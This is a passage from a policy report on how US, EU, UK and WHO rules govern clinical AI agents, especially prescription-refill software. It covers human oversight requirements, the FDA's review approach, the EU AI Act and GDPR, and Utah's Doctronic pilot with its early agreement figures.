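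The FDA is considering a competency-based approach to review before sale, modelled on how physicians train, take licensing exams, practise under supervision and are later reevaluated. A developer would run the product through standard tests and then confirm its performance in clinical conditions. One method is shadow deployment, in which the software processes real cases without affecting care. For example, a refill agent could decide on a month of requests while staff handled them as usual, and reviewers could study where the agent and staff disagreed. The FDA would evaluate the finished product and not only the general-purpose model inside it, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. This makes sense for agents, since the same model may be safe or dangerous depending on which records it can read and which orders it can send.

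Lenz considers these methods largely familiar ones under new names. A test needs a passing score set in advance, and Lenz finds that the paper does not explain how a developer should derive one for software whose outputs vary.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The idea has some merit because small trials miss rare harms. But the first patients would bear the added risk, and the arrangement works only if the agency can act on what the monitoring finds. Lenz thinks some of the controls after sale may require new legal authority, and that the FDA has in practice been reluctant to make such trades.

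On agents, the FDA's discussion paper offers little more than questions. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA thinks some agentic systems may be regulated as devices and others may not, depending on what they do, and that it proposes no distinct framework for them. The discussion paper also does not settle when a generative function counts as a device, or how the paper's two axes relate to the three existing device risk classes. Formal guidance could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance came years later.

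### What the AMA and others asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they conflict. In October 2026, the AMA proposed risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation in devices. The FDA had already suggested something similar, so the AMA's established policies are a better guide to where the two might disagree. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution submitted to the AMA's section for private practice physicians, reproduces several of these policies.

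Under those policies, oversight should depend on factors including the intended use, the evidence of safety, the level of automation and the conditions in which a clinic deploys the system. The last factor, which would include staffing, goes beyond the FDA's two axes.

AMA policy also holds that, with few exceptions, medical decisions should have a "qualified human" in the loop. It defines this person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Taken literally, the definition would exclude the nurse who approves refills at Penn Medicine today. A hospital that adopted it could end up requiring more physician time for a renewal checked by software than for one checked by a nurse, which is hard to justify unless the software is worse than the nurse.

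Other comments concern who should be responsible for the product. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but insists that the framework exclude functions outside the legal definition of a device. It also warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access or discourage investment. The two positions are compatible for software that is clearly a device. But if a developer calls its refill agent administrative, the Chamber's condition could leave provider groups with no FDA requirement to hold the developer to.

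### Why only a licensed person may practise medicine

Every state has a medical practice act that defines the practice of medicine broadly, usually to include diagnosing, treating and prescribing, and makes it an offence to practise without a licence. The US Supreme Court upheld such laws in *Dent v. West Virginia* in 1889, reasoning that almost anyone may need a physician but few people can judge a physician's skill. That reasoning applies at least as well to software. But the licensing requirements assume a human applicant who has a degree, passes examinations and can lose a livelihood for misconduct. A program has no livelihood to lose, though a board that withdrew its authority could stop it in every clinic in the state at once, whereas careless physicians have to be disciplined one at a time.

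State law sets the conditions under which physicians may delegate their work. The Texas Occupations Code, for example, lets a physician delegate a medical act to "a qualified and properly trained person" under the physician's supervision. Legislators wrote such provisions with nurses and assistants in mind. This causes little difficulty for an agent at A2, because the physician signs each prescription and the software is a tool. At A3, a lawyer has to conclude either that the physician is prescribing without ever having seen the request or that no licensed person is prescribing, and both conclusions are awkward. Utah avoided the problem by giving the company Doctronic special permission to renew prescriptions in a pilot.

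Some groups want permanent legislation. Tyroch notes that the Cicero Institute, a policy organisation in Texas, has drafted a model state law for an autonomous AI provider. Tyroch's resolution asks the AMA to draft an opposing model law declaring that AI will not replace a physician in prescribing or managing care. It also asks for a law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI.

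### State laws that require review or bar AI from a role

A few states have passed laws on particular uses of AI. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, if they act within their licence and review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI. The law, Senate Bill 1188, does not expressly require the review to come before the action. The order hardly matters for a drafted visit note, which has no effect until someone reads it, but a physician who reviewed the record of a refill the next morning might comply with this provision even if the patient had already collected the tablets.

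Illinois went further for psychotherapy in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, and it may not conduct therapeutic communication with clients even when a professional is watching. It may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. On the autonomy scale, the law allows A2 for treatment plans and prohibits A3. Therapists may still use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

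Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, in force since July 2025, applies to both developers and clinicians. Companies may not claim that an AI system can provide mental or behavioural health care, or offer a system programmed to do what would count as such care if a person did it. Licensed providers may not use AI in direct care, but they may use it for administrative support if they check its output.

These two laws protect patients in crisis from a chatbot that handles them badly. They are simple to enforce because they ban AI from a role regardless of how well it performs. For the same reason, they would bar a system that helped patients more than leaving them on a waiting list does. Neither has a provision that relaxes the ban as evidence improves, so a legislature would have to amend the law.

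More states have required human review when insurers refuse care. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to decide questions of medical necessity. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to individually review denials based on medical necessity. Medicare's private plans must consider the patient's history and the physician's recommendations when they use AI in coverage decisions, but AMA's *The states are stepping up on health AI regulation* notes that this requirement appeared in an FAQ memo, which is guidance and not formal law. Another California law, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence.

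Little of this law concerns prescriptions. Legislators have acted on therapy chatbots and insurance denials, where harms were publicised and constituents were angry. For refills by AI, most states still rely on practice acts written before anyone had considered the possibility.

### Federal bills on prescribing and pre-emption

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced that January, would allow an AI system to qualify as a prescriber. Federal law requires prescribers to be practitioners "licensed by law". An AI system would meet that requirement if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug involved and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it as a device.

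Both conditions must hold, so the bill alone would not let any system prescribe. It would remove a federal obstacle, but each state could keep its own. It would also settle in practice whether the refill agent is a medical device, because a developer would have to go to the FDA to benefit from the bill. The bill does not limit which drugs a state could include, and it does not require a clinician to monitor the results. Schweikert introduced a similar bill in 2023, and the current one lapses if Congress does not enact it before the current term ends in January 2027.

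Other federal efforts would restrict the states. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. The moratorium exempted generally applicable laws that treat AI like other technology. That exemption would probably have protected medical practice acts, but the Illinois and Nevada laws, which single out AI, would have been at risk.

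In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens to withhold some federal funding from states that keep burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so its effect depends on how courts rule and how much a state needs the money. Tyroch's resolution objects to the order as a limit on states' rights.

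Physicians' organisations have reasons to favour both federal and state regulation. In October 2025, the AMA asked a Senate committee for a coordinated federal approach, saying that fragmented or duplicative rules would slow innovation and confuse clinicians (Henry, 2025, *4 crucial things for Capitol Hill to consider as health AI evolves*). But state law is what limits medical licences to people, and a broad federal override might weaken that rule. The two positions are consistent if the federal government sets standards for products and the states decide who may use them to treat patients. That line is hardest to draw for an agent at A3.

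### What remains unregulated

Decision support that meets the four criteria needs no FDA review, regardless of how many clinicians follow its advice without checking it. Software under enforcement discretion is treated nearly the same way. Most people accept the lack of review for a program that flags low potassium when a physician orders digoxin, a heart drug, because the physician can see the potassium result and the warning is easy to understand. The lack of review is more contentious for a language model that proposes a single treatment.

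The larger regulatory gap is for agents that act on routine matters. A developer may argue to the FDA that its refill agent is administrative and to a state board that the agent is a tool a physician uses. If both arguments succeed, no regulator will have examined the agent before it sends its first prescription, and the only review will be any that the clinic chose to do. Each regulator could reasonably believe that the other is responsible.

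The state boards now dispute that outcome. *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards called in December for tighter oversight of AI tools that deliver medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. The recommendations take effect only where individual boards adopt them. Boards mostly have power over people who hold licences, which software companies do not. To act against a developer, a state would have to prosecute it for practising without a licence or pass a new law. Until then, a board can most easily discipline the physician whose name is on the prescription.

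## What do the European Union, the United Kingdom and the World Health Organization require?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, directly requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. It also places duties on the organisations that use these systems. Neither set of duties will apply to medical devices until August 2028. The United Kingdom has no comparable statute and relies on device law, health service guidance and professional standards. The World Health Organization (WHO) has only issued advice.

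### How a medical system becomes high-risk

Article 6(1) of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces, sets two conditions. The AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU law listed in the Act's Annex I, such as the Medical Device Regulation. That law must also require a third party to assess the product before sale. For medical devices, the third party is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to check products against EU rules.

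A system's status under the AI Act therefore depends on its device class. The Medical Device Regulation has four classes: I (lowest risk), IIa, IIb and III (highest risk). Its Rule 11 puts software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in class I. According to a table by the law firm Hogan Lovells, devices in class IIa and above meet the high-risk conditions, while ordinary class I devices, which need no notified body, do not. Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA* says that most AI devices fall in class IIa or above.

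A program that advises a nurse to renew lisinopril gives information for a treatment decision, so it would be at least class IIa and therefore high-risk. Rule 11 applies less clearly to an agent that sends the renewal itself (A3). Its developer could argue that the agent gives no one information and so belongs in class I, where neither notified-body review nor the high-risk rules would apply. That would be a strange result, because the system with more authority would face fewer checks. A regulator could reply that the agent still produces the information used for a treatment decision, even if it also makes the decision.

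The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave the risk class of regulated products to each sector's own law, and their chapter on these products takes its examples from lifts, toys and gas appliances. The class is easier to determine for closed-loop insulin systems, because Rule 22 of the Medical Device Regulation puts devices that measure the patient and adjust the treatment themselves in class III.

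Annex III of the Act lists uses that are high-risk regardless of device class, including the triage of emergency patients. However, Hogan Lovells notes that a device a hospital makes for its own use is not high-risk under Article 6(1) unless a notified body assesses it. The Medical Device Regulation allows such devices only when no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs. A hospital that builds its own refill agent could still avoid duties that would apply if it bought the same agent from a company.

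### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 applies to the developer, which the Act calls the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the amended text, which requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The developer can build these measures into the product, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

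Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies. For instance, the refill agent's overseer would need to know that the agent reads only the chart. The overseer would also need figures for the whole clinic to monitor the agent, because someone reviewing one prescription at a time would not see a gradual rise in wrongly approved requests.

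Point (b) is unusual because it puts a psychological finding into law. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names, particularly with systems that inform or advise a human decision-maker. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility for this bias between developers and deployers as asymmetric. The developer has to make awareness possible, but the hospital decides how many requests a nurse must clear in an hour, which may matter more. Awareness is also a modest goal, since a developer might meet it with an on-screen warning. Only experiments can show whether such warnings help clinicians catch errors.

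Point (c) concerns interpretation. If the agent labels a renewal "92% confident", for example, the overseer needs to know whether about 92 in 100 such renewals prove safe or the number means something else.

Point (d) covers the power to ignore the system, override it or reverse what it has done. At A2, a clinician can decline to sign. At A3, it may be too late to reverse a renewal, so a delay of a few hours before each prescription leaves the clinic would make this power more useful.

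Point (e) requires a "stop" button or a similar way to halt the system in a safe state. A safe state is easy to picture for a surgical robot, but if someone stops a refill agent with 300 requests waiting, some of those patients will run out of tablets. A safe state would have to include passing the queue to staff, so the clinic would need to keep enough people who still know how to do the work.

None of the five points requires a clinician to approve each action. Paragraph 5 does forbid acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match from a camera, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Act has no such rule for medicine, so Article 14 seems to permit an agent at A3 as long as someone can monitor, override and stop it.

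### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as "the necessary support". A nurse assigned to watch the refill agent but not allowed to switch it off lacks that authority. Support could reasonably include time, but the article sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee.

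The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions for use, and this may be the strictest duty. If the instructions say that a clinician must approve every renewal, a hospital that lets the agent send prescriptions alone is in breach, even though Article 14 does not require approval. Developers therefore have considerable control over how much oversight work hospitals must do. They also have a reason to ask for more than hospitals can deliver, because an instruction to check everything makes it easier to blame the hospital when something goes wrong.

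Hospitals must monitor the system and make sure any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people, they must suspend it and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, which includes serious harm to someone's health, they must inform the developer immediately, before anyone else. They must tell staff before introducing such a system at work, and they must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is short for medicine, because a patient may not connect an injury with a prescription until later, and claims often take years.

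The duty in Article 26 to tell people when an AI system makes or helps make decisions about them covers only the uses listed in Annex III. These include emergency triage but not an ordinary prescription-refill agent. Article 50 requires developers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It would cover an agent that messages patients but probably not one that renews their prescriptions without contacting them.

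### What applies today

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, six days before the first of those rules would have applied. The current dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

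| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain AI practices; provisions on AI literacy (understanding of AI among staff) | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI (Article 50) | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Articles 14 and 26 for Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

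Many systems may stay outside the rules for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply. Under the Act, these systems come within the rules only once their design changes significantly, although the original text required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030. Companies often replace the language model inside a product, and whether the rules then apply will depend on whether that counts as a significant change.

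In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from most of the Act by moving device law from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Only a few provisions apply to products in Section B, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and Council agreed in May 2026 to keep devices in Section A.

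The compromise was a new Article 2(13), which lets the European Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the details by August 2027. This power does not cover the hospital's duties in Article 26, though a new law could still limit them. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, Taylor Wessing expects the EU to settle how the two regimes fit together mainly through the pending revision of device law.

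### When a click does not count as a human decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. The conditions are stricter for health data, so a clinic would generally need suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A patient who consents can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

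For a refill agent at A3, much depends on what counts as significant. Guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities give decisions that affect access to health services as an example, and an automatic refusal that leaves someone without blood pressure tablets plainly qualifies. An automatic approval is less clear because the patient gets what she asked for, but it can still harm her if her potassium is rising. A clinic could let the agent approve requests but send every possible refusal to a person, which would leave only the approvals in question.

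At A2, a clinician signs each prescription, but the same guidelines say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated credit scores, and banks used them to decide on loans. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By analogy, a recommendation that nurses nearly always follow might count as an automated decision, although it would still be A1 on Liu and Liu's scale. The analogy may not hold, because nurses have a professional duty to exercise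 judgement and a court might give that some weight.

A physician who approves forty renewals in a minute has probably not made forty decisions in the sense of Article 22. Inadequate review would be hard to prove in a less extreme case. A high rate of agreement with the software is poor evidence of it, because a careful reviewer will also agree 99% of the time with software that is right 99% of the time. Time per case is somewhat better evidence, but a careful reviewer may need only five seconds for an easy renewal. A clinic could get stronger evidence by including a few unannounced test requests with obvious errors and counting how many the reviewers stop.

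The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar statutory test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The European Commission has proposed changes to the EU's GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that these were still being negotiated after the AI amendments had passed.

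### The United Kingdom

Medical software in Great Britain falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate modern AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them, and in September 2025 it set up an independent National Commission to propose better rules. The Commission published its recommendations on September 10, 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission found many AI devices are declared class I by their own manufacturers, so little is known about their risks and benefits to patients. In earlier research for the Commission, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance.

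The main proposal in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) is staged authorisation. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would gain fuller authorisation by performing well in practice. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices, a public way to look up their safety records, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including fines. Contracts between manufacturers and health care providers would state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff do not carry all the responsibility after deployment.

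The Commission also discussed agents. HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* (2026) reports that a paper put to the Commission's members proposed tiers of regulation based on an agent's level of autonomy. Members welcomed the idea, asked what other factors should count, and advised that agents show capability over time before taking on riskier work, as human professionals do. This resembles the AMA's principle that an agent must earn its authority. The comparison with a junior doctor is imperfect, however, because a junior who handles simple cases well has usually shown judgement that carries over to harder ones, whereas software may not have. An update can also change how the software handles both simple and hard cases.

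These are recommendations from an advisory body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), and the government had yet to respond when they were published. Before the report appeared, Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) saw strong arguments for legally requiring a human in the loop who can override harmful decisions. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, warns that this person can remain nominally responsible for a decision the system has already made. Both can be right, but the second point suggests that a British version of Article 14 would need to address the conditions of review.

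For now, health service guidance fills part of the gap. In April 2025 NHS England issued guidance on AI note-taking tools. It expects clinicians to check the output before anyone acts on it, and hospitals to assess clinical safety and data protection before they deploy the tool. NHS England also considered a tool that summarises with generative AI likely to be a medical device. The MHRA has since taken a narrower view. Under its guidance, as described by HTN, products intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not regulated as devices. A tool that also proposes a diagnosis goes beyond that list. For the simpler tools, the remaining safeguard is the clinician's own check, and no regulator tests whether busy clinicians do it. NHS England was discussing joint guidance on these tools with the health department in May, according to its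 *Board Committee updates* (2026).

The General Medical Council, which registers and disciplines doctors in the United Kingdom, applies its ordinary standards to AI, so doctors remain responsible for the decisions they make when they use it. Under its prescribing guidance, doctors are responsible for any prescription they sign, including a repeat of a drug that a colleague started, and must make sure that it is safe and appropriate. A doctor who signs the refill software's prescriptions without checking them would not meet this standard, even if every prescription were correct.

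The guidance barely covers an agent at A3, because nobody signs at that level. Medicines law fills that gap more firmly than most of the rules above, by requiring an authorised human prescriber, such as a doctor or a suitably qualified nurse or pharmacist, to sign a prescription. The health service lets a doctor sign once for up to a year of repeat supplies, with the pharmacist asking before each one whether anything has changed. A refill agent could perhaps take over some of the work within such an arrangement, but it could not start one.

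### The World Health Organization

WHO's main guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021), states that humans should remain in full control of health systems and medical decisions. A strict reading would rule out an agent that renews prescriptions by itself. But the guidance also allows the degree of oversight to vary with risk, provided that oversight is always meaningful and people can override the machine. A health ministry could therefore cite it for or against allowing such an agent.

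In 2024 WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, the kind of generative AI that handles text, images and other data. The guidance warns about automation bias and advises governments to assign a regulator to assess and approve such models for health care, and to require independent audits after release. It is not binding. WHO's member states can adopt binding regulations on some subjects, as they have for the international spread of disease, but they have adopted none on AI. The guidance probably matters most in countries that have no AI rules and need a starting point for writing them.

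### Possible oversight and actual oversight

| Rule | Must a person be able to oversee the system? | Must a person actually review each case? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes; the developer must design for it | No | Binding for devices from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes; the hospital must appoint someone capable | No, unless the instructions for use say so | Binding for devices from August 2028 |
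| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the patient asks for a human to intervene | Only if the clinic has no exception to rely on | Binding now |
| NHS England on note-taking tools | Yes | Yes, before anyone acts on the output | Guidance |
| General Medical Council | Not its subject | Yes, for each prescription a doctor signs | Enforced through doctors' registration |
| WHO | Recommended | Unclear | Advice |

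The rules for products mostly require that oversight be possible, and the rules for professionals require that someone exercise it. This division is practical because a regulator can inspect a stop button before sale but cannot check whether a nurse is paying attention two years later. The American rules divide similarly. The FDA's exemption for decision support depends on whether a clinician could review the basis for a recommendation, while Illinois requires a therapist to review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts.

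Unlike the other rules, the GDPR lets a court examine whether a clinician who signed off on a decision actually reviewed it. An agent that renews lisinopril prescriptions on its own could therefore comply fully with Article 14 of the AI Act and still break EU law if the clinic never obtained the patient's explicit consent and no statute authorised the arrangement. Adding a clinician who approves the renewals without properly reviewing them would not necessarily make the arrangement lawful.

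## On what terms do AI systems already act without a clinician's approval?

In the United States, clinical AI systems have gained permission to work without a clinician's approval in two main ways. The FDA has authorised a few devices after reviewing trials, including a test for diabetic eye disease in 2018. Utah has signed agreements that each waive state licensing rules for one company and one task. The best known covers Doctronic's prescription renewals, but seven months after the launch a physician was still approving every renewal.

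### The diabetic eye test

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong. Regular eye examinations catch the damage early, but in 2018 the FDA estimated that about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. That April the agency authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first device to detect this damage without a clinician interpreting the images.

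A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs both eyes, and the software returns one of two results. If it finds more than mild disease, the clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient should come back for another test in 12 months. Poor-quality photographs produce no result. The FDA limited the device to people aged 22 and over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease. The device's labelling also warns against use in pregnancy, when the disease can worsen quickly, and in patients with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision.

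The test is arguably only at A1 on Liu and Liu's scale, because clinic staff still make the referral. But the physician who orders it usually can't read retinal photographs, so nobody gives a second opinion on the diagnosis. After a negative result, the patient may go a year without anyone looking at their eyes.

The FDA based its decision on a trial that Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could fully analyse 819 of them. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after brief training. Without seeing the software's results, specialist readers at the University of Wisconsin graded a separate, more detailed set of images of the same eyes.

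The software correctly identified 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%), narrowly above the 85% threshold the investigators had set beforehand. It correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease (its specificity), against a threshold of 82.5%. The software therefore missed about one in eight patients with the disease. This is tolerable for a disease that usually progresses slowly, in people who might otherwise not have been examined. The same rate of missed cases would be much harder to accept in software that decided alone which patients had sepsis.

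The developer also accepted legal responsibility. It carries malpractice insurance for the software's errors when a clinic uses the device as labelled, so the ordering physician is not responsible for the software's diagnosis.

The FDA has since cleared competing products, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, and US insurers gained a billing code for autonomous retinal tests in 2021. In a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues, published in 2024, all the young people with diabetes who were offered the AI test at their clinic visit completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those the clinic referred elsewhere. This is good evidence of better access, but the trial did not measure whether the test preserved sight. Uptake was slow at first: Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims under the new code in a large national database up to mid-2023.

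In 2022, the company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports on chest X-rays with no abnormalities without a radiologist reading them. The software refers any X-ray with a possible abnormality to a radiologist.

### Software that adjusts insulin

Automated insulin pumps go further than the eye test because they deliver a drug. The FDA approved the first one for sale in the United States, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. It uses readings from a glucose sensor to adjust the background dose every five minutes, but the patient still enters meals. When the readings become unreliable, the pump leaves its automatic mode. This is delegated action at A3, and it predates the current argument about agents by several years. The algorithm controls one quantity that it can measure continuously, so a dosing error soon shows up in the readings, whereas a refill agent gets no such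 feedback on a patient's potassium.

At Stanford, Nayak and colleagues (2023) tested smart-speaker software that asked people with type 2 diabetes for their blood sugar readings and told them how much long-acting insulin to take. The software followed a protocol that a clinician had chosen. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 people using it had reached their blood sugar target, compared with 4 of 16 in standard care. However, 16 patients are far too few to show how often such a system would cause dangerously low blood sugar.

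### The legal waiver for Doctronic

Doctronic runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with physicians for $39. In October 2025, it signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which took effect despite its title. The state's Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the licensing laws, also signed. Utah's legislature created the AI office in 2024 and allowed it to suspend state rules temporarily to see how an AI product performs.

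Under the agreement, the division will not treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also waives some telehealth rules, including the duty to give patients their medical records. The waiver covers the physician named on a prescription if that physician only lends their name and has no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this physician as the accountable prescriber of record and licensing standards as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the waiver. A patient can still sue the physician or the company, but the state has promised not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber.

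Before they enrol a patient, companies in the office's prescribing pilots must now insure themselves or buy malpractice cover for harm caused by AI. Their terms of service may not broadly disclaim liability. Either the state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

Federal law requires prescribers to hold a licence, and Utah can't waive that requirement. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA not intervening, and the FDA could change its position.

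### What the software can do and what it knows

A patient who wants more lisinopril opens an account, proves her identity and uploads a photo of the bottle. The software checks her prescription in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It then asks her about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent changes in her health and whether she has had the right blood tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician.

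Complicated or conflicting cases go to a physician, and patients can ask for one at any point. The pharmacy can see that an AI system generated the renewal, and the pharmacist may also send it to a Doctronic physician.

The weak point for lisinopril is the potassium result. Under Penn Medicine's protocol, this result comes from the chart, but the original Utah agreement relied on the patient's account. A patient can truthfully report that she had the test without knowing that her potassium was high. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) made a similar point about blood pressure, which a pharmacist can measure and the software can't.

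In May 2026 Utah considered whether to require access to patients' records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of that access against the information that clinicians across the United States routinely have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair because a physician in a hurry may not open the chart either, although a physician at the patient's own clinic could do so. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists better record access and continuity of care among later improvements to the pilot.

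The original list had about 190 drugs. It left out injectable drugs but included antidepressants, contraceptives and two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. It also included spironolactone, which raises potassium and is riskier when taken with lisinopril, so the agent's check for drug interactions matters. Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic founder, calls the list "very conservative", but the state has since removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

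### Three phases of review

The agreement gives the software independence in stages. In phase one (A2), a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two (A3), the software sends renewals itself, and physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it is sent. In phase three (also A3), they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Phase one originally covered 250 patients. The state later changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, once physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group and the office agrees. The change was sensible because, under the old rule, easy blood pressure renewals could have qualified the software to renew blood thinners without a physician's review.

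Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription refill system launched in January 2026 and was still in phase one seven months later, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Up to that point, the system had only prepared renewals for a physician to approve, although TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes it as renewing prescriptions autonomously. The initial 12-month term ended in October 2026, and any extension needs a new state decision.

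### The first results

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and called the rest overly cautious.

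At these rates, the software would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and neither physician would agree with about 22 of those recommendations. It would also send about 87 patients to a physician unnecessarily. The software therefore erred more often towards caution, which is better for a new system.

The figures come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians. A second physician looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, and might have questioned some that the first approved, so 97% is probably too high. The reviewers judged each case on the information that the software had gathered, so they may have had no way to know about a symptom it failed to ask about. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

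According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that much of the disagreement reflects differences between physicians, which makes the 91% agreement rate look better. But the rate can't show whether the software is safer than a physician, because there is no independent standard like the one the Wisconsin readers provided for the eye test.

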